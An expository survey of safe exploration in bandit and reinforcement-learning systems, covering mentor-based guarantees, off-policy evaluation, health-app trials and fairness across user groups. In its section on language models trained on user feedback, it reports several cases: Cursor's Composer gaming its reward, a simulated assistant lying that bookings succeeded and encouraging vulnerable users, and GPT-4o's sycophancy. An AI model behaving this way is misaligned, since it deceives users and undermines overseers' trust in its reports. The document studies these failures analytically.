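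These conditions give the system a simple test of safety. The system keeps a list of hypotheses, each of which describes how the environment and the advisor behave. An action is safe if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. The system samples a hypothesis, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy under it, but lets the advisor choose whenever the next action fails the test. It can therefore learn to choose the best dose every time, even though the nurse gives that dose only one time in ten.

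Kosoy's bounds use discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. Ignoring constants, when the discount corresponds to a horizon of about a million rounds, regret is about 32,000 and the system consults the advisor about 32 times. But the list of hypotheses must be finite and include the true one. Both figures also grow with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses they are at least 1,000 times larger, which makes the regret bound uninformative at this horizon.

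*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes far less about the mentor, who may follow any policy in a countable class, safe or not. The system collects its most probable models of the world until their combined posterior probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models. It asks the mentor when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor could earn much more reward, or when every policy might earn none.

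Cohen and Hutter prove that, with β close enough to 1, the system probably never causes an event that has never happened before. For a very broad range of events, one of its models agrees with the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. No data can refute this model before the event happens. As long as the model stays among those the system considers, causing the event looks worthless. The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the model's prior probability. If that prior is one in 1,000, β has to be at least 0.99999 to guarantee a chance of failure of at most 1%.

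The designers don't need to describe or even anticipate the event. But the guarantee doesn't cover what the mentor does, and once the mentor has caused an event, it is no longer unprecedented. The system's reward also matches or exceeds the mentor's only in the limit, and only from the state the system has reached by then. Plaut and colleagues class this reward guarantee with the definitions that overlook earlier errors. There is no bound on how long learning takes, and the calculation is intractable except for very simple classes of models.

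### Fallible mentors and false similarity

Real mentors make mistakes, and these affect each method differently. If a doctor has a 0.1% chance of causing irreparable harm in each round, a system with zero regret in Plaut and colleagues' sense still has a 63% chance of causing it within 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues argue that it may be better to avoid high-stakes applications that lack an almost perfectly safe mentor. In Kosoy's method, the safety test is no longer valid if the advisor sometimes enters traps, because "the advisor might do this" no longer implies "this is safe".

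A mentor may be better at acting than at supervising. Cohen and Hutter observe that a person might never stumble into a complicated disaster but still fail to recognize that a system is heading for one. This favors asking mentors what they would do over asking them to watch and intervene. But Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a single fixed policy, and two doctors on different shifts may answer the same question differently.

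A system can also misjudge which situations are similar. Suppose the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps by 5 percentage points at 3 mm. A system that treats size as a single smooth scale will treat spots of 2.9995 mm and 3.0005 mm as alike. If all 32 mistakes from the earlier example fall across this jump, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 19% instead of 97%. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the spots would place the two sizes far apart. The system needs only a reliable measure of how far each new situation is from earlier ones, not the description itself. However, their proof requires this measure to be perfect, and they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly remains a major open problem. Methods based on hypotheses don't need a measure of distance, but they require the truth to be among the hypotheses, and it isn't when the model is misspecified.

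Human attention is also scarce. At one minute per question, a person would need about 530 hours to answer the 32,000 questions for a single feature, and about 8,900 hours to answer the 534,000 for ten features.

### Abstaining without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) argues that it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor. The system in the paper has no mentor, but it can always abstain for a reward of exactly 0. If it doesn't abstain, it *commits* to a policy it already has, and the reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its average reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

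A rule that always commits in the first round, however far the situation is from familiar ones, can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Caution doesn't always prevent large losses either. Suppose there are T rounds, every situation is at distance T from the familiar one, and committing earns either 1 everywhere or 1 − LT at that distance. Committing once may lose about LT, while never committing may forgo 1 in every round. Regret is therefore of order T in the worst case, whatever the system does.

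Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar situation, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until the data show, with high confidence, that committing there does harm. It then abstains in that cell permanently. With one feature and a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8 and the cells are about 0.01 wide.

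Regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of situations, but the bound is weak. With one feature, it is about 1.9 million after a million rounds, ignoring constants and the loss from abstaining outside the region. A system that always abstained would lose at most 1 million over the same period, and the bound is lower than that system's maximum loss only after roughly 25 million rounds. The operator must also know L and the noise level, and the proof assumes that situations are drawn independently from one distribution.

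Abstaining has to be harmless, too, and a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation.

The trusted region also grows with the horizon, so a longer run permits larger single losses. Under the product of chances, a longer run instead requires more care in every round. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any loss in their model becomes acceptable if the run is long enough. This suits an operator whose losses are financial, but not one whose system could injure people.

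## Exploration in running services

*Off-policy evaluation* checks a new policy against records of what an old one did, so a service can rule out some bad actions without trying them on anyone. A simple average of the records can mislead, because the old policy chose which action each user got.

Suppose half of a service's visitors are younger and half are older. If 10% of younger visitors and 2% of older ones accept message B, then 6% of all visitors would accept it if everyone saw it. The old policy showed B to 10% of younger visitors and 90% of older ones. Among 10,000 recorded visitors, 500 younger people saw B and 50 accepted, while 4,500 older people saw it and 90 accepted. The simple average for B is 140 out of 5,000, or 2.8%, which makes it look much worse than message A, at 5%.

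*Inverse probability weighting* corrects this by giving more weight to actions that the old policy rarely took. Each acceptance from a younger visitor counts 10 times, and each one from an older visitor counts 1.11 times. The total is 600 per 10,000 visitors, which is the correct 6%. In general, the estimated average reward of a new policy π is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

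where π₀ is the old policy, and x_i, a_i and r_i are the context, action and reward in record i. The method needs no model of how people respond, so a misspecified model can't distort the estimate. It does need the exact probability of each action at the moment of choice, and it assumes that people still respond as they did when the service collected the records.

The weights make the estimate noisy. If the old policy showed B to a random 5% of visitors, each acceptance gets a weight of 20. With 10,000 records and a true rate of 6%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, roughly the same as in a direct test on 500 people. This method can't evaluate an action that the old policy never took, because the formula would divide by zero.

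### Keeping every probability above a floor

UCB1's records are poorly suited to this purpose. In the earlier example, it was certain to show message B to visitor 26, so A had a probability of zero in that round. Thompson sampling gave B a probability of 34%, so the record can be used to evaluate either message. But Thompson sampling can also push probabilities close to zero. After 100 showings without an acceptance, B's probability was 0.07%, and the next record of B would have a weight of about 1,400.

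An operator can prevent this with a *probability floor*, a minimum probability for every action. A floor of 0.1 caps the weight at 10. If B is at the floor, the standard error from 10,000 records is about 0.8 percentage points.

Like a constant ε in ε-greedy, the floor causes losses for as long as it stays in place. If B is the better message, the service loses 100 acceptances per 100,000 visitors. With 1,000 articles, the floor can't be higher than 0.1%, and weights can reach 1,000.

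Another way to limit noise is to *clip* the weights, replacing any weight above a chosen cap with the cap. When rewards can't be negative, clipping can only lower the estimate on average. This bias is acceptable if the aim is to avoid overrating a new policy.

### Requiring evidence before release

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turned these estimates into a safety test, an approach called high-confidence policy improvement. The operator splits the records into two parts, uses one to choose a new policy, and uses the other to calculate a lower bound on its average reward. The new policy replaces the old one only if this bound is above a required level. The test uses separate records because the policy that looks best on one set of records usually does so partly by luck.

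Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, give the bound as

$$\bar{z} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,s^2}{n-1}} - \frac{7\,z_{\max}\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Here z is the clipped weight times the reward, z̄ and s² are its average and variance in the records, z_max is its largest possible value, and δ is the accepted chance of error. Suppose B must reach a rate of 5%, its observed rate is 6%, and the old policy showed B to a random 5% of visitors. With 10,000 records and δ = 5%, the lower bound is 1.3%, so the service can't release B. The service needs about 120,000 records, or about 60,000 if the old policy showed B to 10% of visitors.

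Kiyohara and colleagues studied recommenders that add items missing from their records. Their method, Safe OPG, adjusts a policy step by step to raise its estimated reward. Whenever the lower bound on the new policy's reward falls below 95% of the old policy's reward, the method pushes the new policy to imitate successful recommendations in the records.

Safe OPG was tested in a simulation built from about a million MovieLens film ratings, with 800 films that the old policy could recommend and 200 new ones. It never fell below the limit in any setting. Ordinary off-policy learning often fell below it when the old policy was nearly optimal, because its reward model overrated bad films. But Safe OPG hardly ever recommended new films, even when the old policy was worse than choosing at random. The old policy's records contain no new films, so the lower bound assigns zero reward to recommending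 one.

Their second method, DEPSUE, releases several policies in turn and applies the limit to their average. If one policy earns 105% of the old policy's reward, the next needs only 85% to keep the average at 95%. Like a floor on total reward, a limit on the average lets slack build up, so an individual release can fall below the limit.

The table gives results from a simulation with 10,000 document labels as actions, 2,000 of them new. Each cell gives the result when the old policy was poor, then the result when it was nearly optimal.

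| Method | Runs below the limit, out of 30 | Reward relative to the old policy | Share of new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary off-policy learning | 30; 30 | 84%; 56% | 17%; 13% |
| Old policy plus 5% random trials of new actions | 0; 0 | 99%; 98% | 5%; 5% |
| Safe OPG | 0; 0 | 109%; 104% | 9%; 1% |
| DEPSUE with five releases | 0; 2 | 103%; 97% | 11%; 2% |

DEPSUE fell below the limit in two runs, although Kiyohara and colleagues describe it as satisfying the limit perfectly. None of their tests involved live users. They call this one a real-world experiment because the documents are real.

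The random trials did well for such a simple method. If rewards can't be negative, using 5% of rounds for new actions keeps at least 95% of the old policy's expected reward. This method also tried more new actions than DEPSUE when the old policy was nearly optimal. But DEPSUE earned more and explored more when the old policy was poor.

### News and recommendations

The best-known early evidence from a large service comes from Yahoo's front page. Li, Chu, Langford and Schapire (2010) used records of more than 33 million visits in which Yahoo had shown readers randomly chosen articles. They replayed these visits to a bandit rule and counted only those where the random article matched the rule's choice, which is about one visit in 20 if 20 articles are equally likely.

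A linear UCB rule that used readers' features got an estimated 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored those features. This off-policy estimate uses clicks from real readers, but the rule never chose what they saw. It counts only immediate clicks.

The benefits of exploration may come much later, for example when a listener discovers a new kind of music. A large online experiment by Chen and colleagues (2021), cited by Kiyohara and colleagues, found that several ways of encouraging exploration in a recommender improved long-term engagement.

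An ordinary A/B test can miss part of this benefit. Suppose a music service explores new songs with half its users, who listen 1% less as a result. The system recommends the good songs it discovers to everybody, which raises listening by 3% in both groups. The test then shows a 1% loss from exploration, although both groups listen more than they would have without it. To measure the full effect, the service could divide the songs as well as the users, so that each group benefits only from what its own members helped to discover.

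### Timing health prompts

Oralytics is an app that works with a sensor-equipped toothbrush and prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush well. Its designers had data from an earlier study of 32 people's brushing over 28 days, but its participants received no messages, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022). The designers therefore could not use off-policy evaluation and had to test their algorithm on simulated people first.

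*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial that followed. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles used the app for 70 days each. Twice a day, the app used a version of Thompson sampling to decide whether to send a prompt. The reward combined brushing quality with a penalty for prompts likely to make later ones less effective. Because there were only 140 decisions per person, the system fitted one linear model to everybody's data and updated it every Sunday. In simulations based on the trial data, this shared model did only slightly better than separate ones, with average brushing scores of 69.7 and 69.4 seconds respectively.

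The system's designers deliberately kept the choice of whether to send a prompt random, with its probability held within set limits. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the designers did this so that the system could continue to learn and researchers could analyse the data afterwards. With limits of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, no record would need a weight above 5 in an analysis that weights each record by the inverse of the probability of the choice made. HeartSteps, an earlier system that prompted people to be physically active, also kept its probabilities away from 0 and 1.

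The designers prepared a fallback rule for each of three kinds of failure:

- If a new schedule of prompts doesn't reach the phone, the app uses the last one it received.
- If the system can't build a schedule, it sends each prompt with a probability of 0.5.
- If data are missing or malformed, the system stores what it has but doesn't learn from it.

The trial needed all of these precautions. Two-day outages in November and January affected 23 and 24 participants respectively, but their apps kept working from older schedules. Staff also checked daily whether anyone was getting too many or too few prompts, and were to contact the engineers if so. Despite these precautions, an engineering fault made the data from seven participants unusable, leaving 72 participants for analysis. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes that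 the brushing and app data came from outside systems that the algorithm's developers didn't control.

Trella and colleagues tested whether the system had learned anything by repeatedly simulating the trial with no benefit from prompts in a given situation, then comparing the results with what the system had learned from real people. The comparison supported the system's finding that an evening prompt helped people who brushed poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. It also supported the finding that a morning prompt didn't help frequent users who already brushed well. In another situation, the system appeared to have learned that prompts worked, but simulations in which they had no effect often produced the same pattern.

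This is good evidence that a bandit can learn something useful from a few dozen people, but it doesn't show that Oralytics improves dental health. Everybody in the trial received the app, and Trella and colleagues left the main analysis of its prompts to separate work.

### Stopping a harmful variant early

A fixed test can expose thousands of people to a harmful message before anyone looks at the results. But looking early and often makes false alarms more likely. An analyst who applies an ordinary 5% significance test after each of 10 equal batches has about a 19% chance of a false alarm, or about 25% with 20 batches.

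*Sequential tests* allow continuous checking without this inflation. Suppose a health service shows a new message to half of its users and the old one to the rest. If the new message is harmless, someone who unsubscribes is equally likely to have seen either message. If it doubles the unsubscribe rate, two thirds of the people who unsubscribe will have seen it. The service keeps a score that starts at 1. Each time someone unsubscribes, it multiplies the score by 4/3 if that person saw the new message and by 2/3 if they saw the old one.

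When the new message is harmless, the average multiplier is 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The service can therefore check the score after every unsubscription and withdraw the message if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test.

If the message raises the unsubscribe rate from 1% to 2%, the test stops after about 55 unsubscriptions on average, which takes about 3,700 users across both groups. If the message raises the rate to 5%, about 600 users are enough. But if the rate rises by less than about 41%, the score tends to shrink, and the test will usually never stop. The service can detect smaller increases by averaging several scores, each designed for a different increase. If an adaptive rule changes the share of users who see the new message, the multipliers must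 change too, because a harmless message shown to 10% of users, for example, will account for about 10% of unsubscriptions.

A stopping rule protects users only against the harms it measures. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (Zhang, Fiez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that checks for more harms. An adaptive rule first selects the most promising of many new versions, and an A/B test then compares that version with the current one. The new version goes live only if it does better on every metric, such as revenue, safety and engagement. This answers Spotify's objection that a bandit maximizes a single number, although Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure only in numerical experiments.

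### Language models that learn from user reactions

Some companies now train language models directly on how users react to them. Cursor, a code editor, suggests what a programmer might type next. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

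$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the best policy shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

The training method makes suggestions more likely if they earned a high reward and less likely if they earned a low one. It needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version, collects reactions and updates it again. In September 2025, each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, and the main gain was fewer unwanted ones.

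In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release an improved version every five hours, after checking that it hasn't become worse on a set of tests. In A/B tests, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

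Large consumer services also update models daily using data from their users. Taobao does this with a model that suggests shopping searches, using rewards based on clicks. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that the daily updates raised the click rate in a ten-day A/B test. *InitGen* (September 2026) describes a model that suggests queries to users of OPPO's phone assistant and learns every day from their recent interactions. The assistant has more than 150 million monthly users.

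### When the reward itself is wrong

A wrong response model predicts the recorded reward badly, as in the earlier reminder example, and comparing the recorded rewards of different actions can expose the mistake. A *wrong reward* doesn't measure what the operator wants, so a system may predict and maximize it perfectly and still do harm. If a programmer accepts a suggestion with a hidden bug, Cursor's simplified reward is 0.75, and a model that gets better at predicting acceptance will make more such suggestions.

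Regret doesn't reveal a wrong reward, because it is calculated from the recorded reward. An A/B test doesn't reveal it either, unless the test measures something other than that reward. Training on real users removes the errors that come from simulating people, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their account of Composer, but it doesn't correct a wrong reward.

Cursor's Composer model learned to exploit two faults in its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

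Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users, who want to get something done and will object if the model doesn't help. This is plausible when users can see the failure, but often they can't. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a travel assistant whose booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

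They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a method called KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each response. (OPPO's assistant uses KTO and a variant of it.) Other language models played the users. In one set of conversations, users described wanting to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and "gameable" users gave positive feedback if the assistant encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

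This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If 2% of users are gameable, a random check of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none with a gameable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed little change, and no change when only 2% of users were gameable.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in safety data, even at 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another language model to remove harmful examples worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

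Williams and colleagues simulated all the users, and they acknowledge that some of the reactions were unrealistic. Their results show that this training method can produce a model that finds and exploits vulnerable users if those users' feedback rewards it, but not how many real users would give such feedback.

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI said 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the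 company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because users had responded well. The A/B test correctly measured what users liked, which was part of what the update rewarded, so it could not show that the reward was wrong.

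The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had judged the model's behavior unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The company has since committed to blocking releases over behavior problems such as deception, even when the A/B results look good.

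## Who bears the cost of exploration

In Williams and colleagues' simulations, averages hid the harm to the 2% of users who were gameable. Regret can hide large losses to a few users in the same way, because it adds up losses over all users.

Suppose a health service sends a monthly reminder to 100,000 people, and 6% of them act on it if they get the version that suits them best. One policy sends a random half of them a version that only 5% act on, which loses 500 responses a month. Another policy sends 90,000 people their best version, but the other 10,000, who read a different language, get one that only 1% act on. This also loses 500 responses a month.

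The two policies have equal regret but distribute it differently across people. Over a year, a person who always got the best version would act on 0.72 reminders on average. Random assignment lowers this to 0.66 for everybody. The language policy leaves it at 0.72 for most people and lowers it to 0.12 for the minority. To see the difference, the operator has to calculate regret separately for each group, which requires knowing each person's group.

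In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues raised ethical questions about systems that run their own experiments on users. They argued that the risks had received too little attention, especially in transportation and health care.

### How one group's data can hurt another

An *externality* is a side effect that one party's presence has on another. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues measure it in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) by running the same algorithm twice, once on the whole population and once on a minority alone. If the minority has higher regret in the run on the whole population, the majority's presence has hurt the minority.

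One example is a navigation service that has to learn which of two bridges is better. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either. Out of a million trips, 950,000 must therefore use the top bridge, 47,500 must use the bottom one, and 2,500 can use either.

Suppose drivers arrive on time 50% of the time over the top bridge and 48% over the bottom one, and the service uses linear UCB with the narrowest margin that Raghavan and colleagues' theorem allows. After a million trips, the top bridge's margin is only 0.8 percentage points, because the majority has supplied so much data on it, while the bottom bridge's is still 3.3 points. This 2.5-point difference exceeds the 2-point gap in performance, so the service keeps sending drivers who could use either bridge to the worse one. These drivers lose about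 50 on-time arrivals. If the service had only the minority's data, it would have less data on the top bridge than on the bottom one, and these drivers would nearly always take the top bridge and lose almost nothing.

This loss occurs even though the two groups' interests don't conflict. Sending everyone who has a choice over the top bridge is best for the minority and does not make the majority worse off. If the bottom bridge is the better one, the effect reverses, and the minority has about 50 fewer late arrivals because of the majority's data.

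Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two runs. In their proof, the bridges differ by only 1/√T, too little to tell reliably from T trips which is better. Minority regret is of order √T in one run and constant in the other. The harm is smaller than these growth rates suggest. With a million trips, the gap is 0.1 percentage points, so the 2,500 drivers with a choice can lose at most 2.5 on-time arrivals between them. The theorem shows that extra data can make a group worse off, but gives little indication of how large the harm is in practice.

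Raghavan and colleagues also treat exploration as an externality between individuals, a burden imposed on the current user for the benefit of future users. Greedy choice avoids that burden and can work well when users are varied enough.

Raghavan and colleagues show that enough variety also nearly removes the harm between groups. They assume that the features of every action include random variation with standard deviation ρ, and that the system updates its estimates in batches. The greedy rule's minority regret, averaged over the prior, is then at most about the batch length times the minority regret of any other algorithm, whether that algorithm runs on everyone or only on the minority. The required batch length grows as 1/ρ², so halving ρ quadruples the bound.

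The proof works because varied data on some users can replace data on others. If a new user's features are the average of two earlier users' features, we can simulate the new user's reward by averaging the two earlier rewards and adding some noise. The theorem doesn't apply to the bridges because they have no such variation, and a trip over one gives no information about the other.

### When a system learns what the majority likes

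With the bridges, one policy is best for everybody. If groups have different tastes and the system can't tell them apart, it tends to learn what the largest group wants. In *Ethical Bandits*, Rombach, Liberali and Li (2025) argue that banning the use of demographic data can therefore harm the minorities the ban is meant to protect.

Rombach and colleagues used records of about 45 million visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when Yahoo showed visitors randomly chosen articles. One anonymized variable, related to age or gender, divided the visitors into a majority of 71%, an intermediate group of 16% and a minority of 12%. The minority clicked most often, on about 7% of articles, compared with 3% for the majority. The researchers then simulated Thompson sampling on 500,000 visits, using the click rates from one batch of these records.

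The "blind" version in the table learns one click rate per article, regardless of group. The "oracle" learns a separate rate for each group and uses it to choose articles for that group's visitors. The other three use the group rates only to set each article's share of showings, then draw articles in those proportions for every visitor. An internal office could hold the group data and pass on only the shares. The egalitarian rule sets the shares to maximize the score of the worst-off group, the utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the group scores, and the proportional rule maximizes their product.

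The scores are click rates, rescaled so that a group's favorite article scores 1. All figures are averages over ten runs and cover only the last 10% of visits.

| Rule | Majority's score | Intermediate group's score | Minority's score | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 3,017 |
| Blind | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 2,708 |
| Egalitarian | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 2,622 |
| Utilitarian | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2,566 |
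| Proportional | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2,572 |

The minority clicked 47% less often under the blind rule than under the oracle, mainly because of group size. When Rombach and colleagues made the three groups equally large, the blind rule settled on articles that scored 1.00 with the former minority and 0.69 with the former majority. On data where all groups liked the same articles, every rule scored at least 0.97 with every group.

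These losses remain after the system has finished learning, so more data won't reduce them. Members of the minority supply data like everyone else, but the learned policy serves them badly.

The case for the three fairness rules depends on how much weight each group gets. Rombach and colleagues measure welfare by adding up the three group scores, and the blind rule does worst by that measure. But this gives a group with 12% of visitors the same weight as one with 71%. When every visitor counts equally, the fairness rules still help the minority but lower the average score, from 0.92 under the blind rule to 0.82 under the egalitarian rule and 0.78 under the other two.

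The study probably also overstates what a ban on demographic data would do. The blind rule has no information about visitors, whereas a real news site could use what each person has read before. The paper's list of sensitive categories from European data protection law, such as ethnic origin and religion, also doesn't include age or gender. The simulation is therefore better evidence about systems that can't personalize than about the effects of any particular law.

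### Recommendations that users would choose to follow

Many services can only recommend options, so users can decline to explore. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) explains that they usually would, because a user who explores bears the downside alone while many later users benefit.

Suppose everybody believes that restaurant A has a quality of 8 with probability 75% and of 4 with probability 25%, for an average of 7. Restaurant B is new and equally likely to be a 0 or a 10, for an average of 5. A single visit reveals a restaurant's quality, and diners share what they learn. The first diner goes to A. If A turns out to be an 8, nobody ever tries B, even though there is a 50% chance that B is better.

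*Incentivized exploration* gets around this by using what the site knows and the diner doesn't. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, credit the idea to work by Kremer, Mansour and Perry from 2014. Their own method hides one exploring user among many others who get the best-known option. For the restaurants, it works like this:

1. The site sends the first nine diners to A and learns its quality.
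2. If A is a 4, the site sends all of the next nine diners to B, which now looks better.
3. If A is an 8, it sends eight of them to A and one, chosen at random, to B.

A diner who is told to visit B doesn't know why. The chance that A is a 4 is 25%, and the chance that A is an 8 and this diner is the explorer is 75%/9, or about 8%. So three times out of four, the diner is sent to B because A is bad, and B is better by 1 on average. One time in four, the diner is exploring, and B is worse by 3 on average. The gains and losses balance, so the diner has no reason to ignore the advice.

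With smaller groups, the explorer would be a larger share of those sent to B, and diners would refuse to go. In general, the group size L must satisfy

$$L \ge 1 + \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\mathbb{E}[\max(Y, 0)]}$$

where μ_A and μ_B are the average qualities that diners expect beforehand, and Y is how much better B looks than A once the site has data on A. For the restaurants, this is 1 + 2/0.25 = 9.

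Learning is much slower with this method, which may need 18 diners to learn about both restaurants, while a site that could tell people where to eat would need two. If the chance that A is a 4 were only 1%, each group would need 297 diners, and the method could take 594 in total. If A were certain to be a 6 or an 8, nothing the site learned about A could make B look better than A, and nobody would agree to try B.

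This delay matters less over a long run. Mansour and colleagues prove that their full algorithm still has regret of order √T, compared with T^(2/3) for the earlier method of Kremer and colleagues when rewards are noisy. But the startup phase adds a fixed amount of regret that depends on the prior, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of options.

The method also works only if users trust the site to follow its announced policy, work out what its advice implies, and care only about the average outcome. The site must also withhold some of its information. If diners could read a review that rated A an 8, the explorer would see that the advice was bad and go to A instead.

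### A guarantee based on what the system knows

Mansour and colleagues argue that their method is fair because users never expect to do worse by following a recommendation than by ignoring it. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, object that the system may have data showing that the recommended option is likely worse. Suppose a restaurant site has found that restaurant A scores an 8, and it sends one diner to restaurant B, whose expected score is 5. The diner accepts only because they don't know A's score and think it might be a 4.

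Bahar and colleagues therefore require every recommendation to be at least as good as the user's default, judged by everything the *system* knows. The default is what users would choose on their own. The system may pick randomly among several options, provided that

$$\sum_{r} p_r\, \mathbb{E}[X_r \mid h] \ge \mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid h]$$

where p_r is the chance of recommending option r, X_r is its reward, X_1 is the reward of the default, and h is everything the system has seen so far. Under this rule, the restaurant site could never try B after finding that A is an 8.

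The rule allows more exploration when there are more options. In an example from Bahar and colleagues, the default's reward is a whole number from 0 to 30, the second option's is from 0 to 20, and the third's is from 0 to 10. Every value is equally likely, so the averages are 15, 10 and 5. One trial reveals an option's reward, and the first user always gets the default. What the system may do next depends on the result:

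- If the default earns 5 or less, the system may try both of the other options.
- If it earns 8, the system may try the third option only as part of a lottery. Recommending the second option 60% of the time and the third 40% of the time gives an average of exactly 8.
- If it earns more than 10, the system may never try anything else. This happens about 65% of the time.

If the default earns 8 and the second option turns out to earn 16, the system can explore more. It can recommend the third option with a probability of up to 8/11, or 73%, because the second option's 16 makes up for the third option's expected 5.

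In this example, the guarantee reduces the long-run average reward only slightly. A system that tried everything would eventually earn about 17.5 per user on average, compared with 17.3 under the guarantee and 15 from the default alone. The loss can be far larger in other cases. In Bahar and colleagues' worst case with 30 options and rewards from 0 to 30, unrestricted exploration earns at least 19 times as much as exploration under the guarantee.

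Learning also slows down. With three options and a maximum reward of 30, exploration takes around 120 users in the paper's analysis, compared with three if it is unrestricted. If users must also be willing to follow the advice, as in incentivized exploration, only about one user in every 600 can explore under the paper's formula.

This guarantee applies to a user's expected reward before the lottery is drawn, not to the option the lottery selects. When the default earns 8, a user who draws the third option can expect only 5, and the system knows this when it makes the recommendation. Bahar and colleagues also define a stricter guarantee, under which every option the system might recommend must be at least as good as the default. In the example, this hardly lowers long-run earnings any further, but in the worst case it can reduce them by another large factor. The strictest standard would permit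 only greedy choice, and Bahar and colleagues accept that banking or health care may require it.

### Do later gains repay early losses?

One defense of exploration is that later users' gains make up for early users' losses, and in total they often do. In the restaurant example, if A is an 8, the explorer loses 3 on average by trying B, but there is an even chance that B is a 10. Each later visit by anyone therefore gains 1 on average, so three later visits make up for the loss.

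However, the gains may go to other people. In Mansour and colleagues' model, each user visits only once, so no explorer can use what they learned on a later visit. Even a returning user may lose from a particular trial. If A is known to be worth 8, a user who tries B and finds it is worth 10 gains 2 immediately and 2 more on each return visit, but a user who finds it is worth 0 loses 8, and their later visits to A are no better than before.

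The reply is much stronger when the same people face many such choices. Suppose nine regulars take random turns trying new restaurants, and each restaurant has the same odds as B. Each regular has a one-in-nine chance of being the one to try a given restaurant, with an average loss of 3, so the expected loss is about 0.33 per restaurant. Each later visit brings an expected gain of 1, so one later visit per restaurant is enough to leave each regular better off on average. Over a hundred restaurants, the luck largely evens out. The Oralytics trial was partly like this, because each participant faced 140 decisions and could benefit later from what the system had learned from earlier prompts.

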